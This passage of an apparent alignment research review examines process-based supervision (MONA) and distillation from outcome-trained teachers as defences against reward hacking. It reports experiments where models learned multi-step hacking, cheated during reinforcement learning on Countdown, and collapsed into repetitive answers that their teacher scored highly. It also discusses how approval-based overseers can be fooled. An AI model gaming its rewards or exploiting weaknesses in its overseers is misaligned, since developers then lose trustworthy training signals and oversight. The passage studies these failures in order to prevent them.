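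Short steps would help limit hidden computation and keep plans understandable. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage. A natural step might be a single turn of dialogue or a single request to a website. They warn that the limit on step size could be severe for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows where it would lie. Short steps also can't make up for an unsuitable judge, such as an outcome-trained teacher that rewards the first token of a long exploit.

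The choice of overseer matters most for the claim that training never rewards gaming results. An overseer who sees no results can't reward a step because it worked, and one who never learned from results has less reason to favour exploits that tend to work. In the loan experiment, hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from a frozen model's results.

The successful experiments suggest that the second requirement does not have to be met in full. The overseer was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had already been through reinforcement learning, some of which may have rewarded outcomes. When it was asked narrow questions, such as whether a test was valid and correct, its approval still did not lead to multi-step hacking. This is mildly encouraging for developers who can't afford human judges, although the experiments did not compare overseers with different training histories.

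A more capable overseer isn't necessarily a better one. Cui and colleagues found that their student model collapsed into long, repetitive answers that its teacher scored highly, and they saw a similar pattern with two larger teachers. The student recovered when they excluded the worst answers from training, and training it beforehand to produce cleaner answers prevented the collapse. Both remedies required someone to recognise bad answers without relying on the teacher's scores.

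A trustworthy teacher can also repair some damage. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to restore good behaviour in models that had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. In Tang and Yen's experiments, however, supervised fine-tuning on safety data made the student models less likely to avoid harm.

The last condition is to do no outcome training afterwards, including training a student to imitate its own successful attempts. This also preserves the claim that training never rewards gaming results. The Countdown experiments strongly support this condition, since most of the students' cheating appeared during later reinforcement learning. It would be hard to enforce commercially because so many students go on to reinforcement learning.

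Greenblatt considers a compromise in which the developer labels demonstrations by their source. Those from the strong model would follow "Potentially misaligned AI:", and those from a weaker, trusted model would follow "Fully aligned AI:". The developer would then do a small amount of reinforcement learning using only the second label, hoping to improve the student's ability without bringing back the strong model's character. Greenblatt isn't sure that this would work.

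### What strict process supervision gives up

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Byrnes argues that for very capable systems the cost might be "potentially infinite", because they could be unable to do anything significant. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel bolts. The question might be essential, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Since training rewards only approval, the auditor has to distinguish the useful proposal from perhaps a million that look much like it. Byrnes expects that this would require the auditor to repeat much of the project.

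He expects particular trouble with gathering information. A system working on lidar might request $225 to buy a laser-safety standard, citing uncertainty about how to calculate a legal limit. Auditors can judge whether the question would puzzle them, but not whether the system can already answer it. Training therefore favours requests that look informative to auditors, which may not be the ones the system needs.

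The objection about context seems weaker for language models than for the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind. Much of what a language-model agent learns during a project is in its written record, and a model helping the auditor could read all of it before judging a step. The objection about information is harder to answer, because a reasoning trace may not show the information a model has. Reducing the hidden thinking within each step would ease Byrnes's worry about sudden betrayal, but he doubts that such a system could do much useful work. He grants that process supervision may have no downside today, or may even help.

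Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder. An overseer judging it in advance would not have approved it for its real merits, so MONA would probably not have taught it. They think better monitoring is enough for current systems, so they don't recommend MONA for those. They see it as preparation for systems whose failures people can't detect.

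They also prove that MONA can do at least as well as imitation. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that an expert policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$. If the approval for an action is the expert's expected reward from the situation $s'$ that follows, the MONA agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')] \big)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward. Suppose an expert chooses equally often between two moves, after which it would succeed 50% and 80% of the time. An imitator succeeds 65% of the time, while a MONA agent picks the better move and succeeds at least 80% of the time.

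This guarantee does little to establish safety, because the proof treats approval as a forecast of measured reward. If the measure has a loophole, the action with the highest approval may be the one that leads to it. An overseer who judges steps without forecasting the measured result is safer, but the theorem doesn't show that a student trained on that overseer's approval will outperform an imitator.

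Christiano's view lies between the two. He doubts that pure imitation could compete, and he sees a good chance that process rewards would not be enough. Developers would then need new techniques or some careful use of outcomes. He thinks technical safety work is useful partly because it reduces how much capability people have to give up, and a method too uncompetitive for anyone to use doesn't do that.

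### Borrowing the skill of an outcome-trained teacher

DeepSeek's small students were competitive although they learned only by imitation. This doesn't quite refute Christiano, because outcome training had already improved the model they imitated. Skill gained through outcome training is easy to transfer to another model. Gan and colleagues used a teacher trained with GRPO to score attempts by a student built on the same base model. Even when they trained the student only on attempts that their filter would normally discard, its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 26.3% to 43.4%, which shows that filtering removes useful training signal.

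When a program can check the whole solution exactly, training a student on an outcome-trained teacher's solutions avoids much of the tradeoff between safety and ability. The developer can keep the teacher's honest solutions and remove its exploits, as in Countdown, and the student gains abilities that people might never have demonstrated. The student could still pick up hidden traits from the teacher, but starting it from an unrelated base model reduces that risk.

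In hardware design or safety research, no such check exists. If the teacher produces its own equivalent of move 37, the developer can keep a demonstration that nobody understands, and the student gains the skill but becomes harder to understand. Or the developer can remove the demonstration and accept the loss of performance that Farquhar and colleagues describe. That loss arises under MONA because people can't judge surprising plans, which also makes a filter unreliable.

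People can take their time reviewing stored demonstrations. Experts came to understand AlphaGo's move 37 after the game, and a developer could likewise hold a puzzling demonstration out of training until experts can explain why it is good. If the experts know the outcome, it influences what they accept, but they would still reject an exploit unless they found an explanation for it convincing.

Such review is impractical for a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. At ten minutes a sample, it would take one person about 67 working years. A much smaller dataset may sometimes be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* used R1 solutions to fewer than 1,000 problems, and one person could review those solutions in about six months at an hour each. However, they were solutions to competition mathematics problems with known answers, which are unusually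 easy to check.
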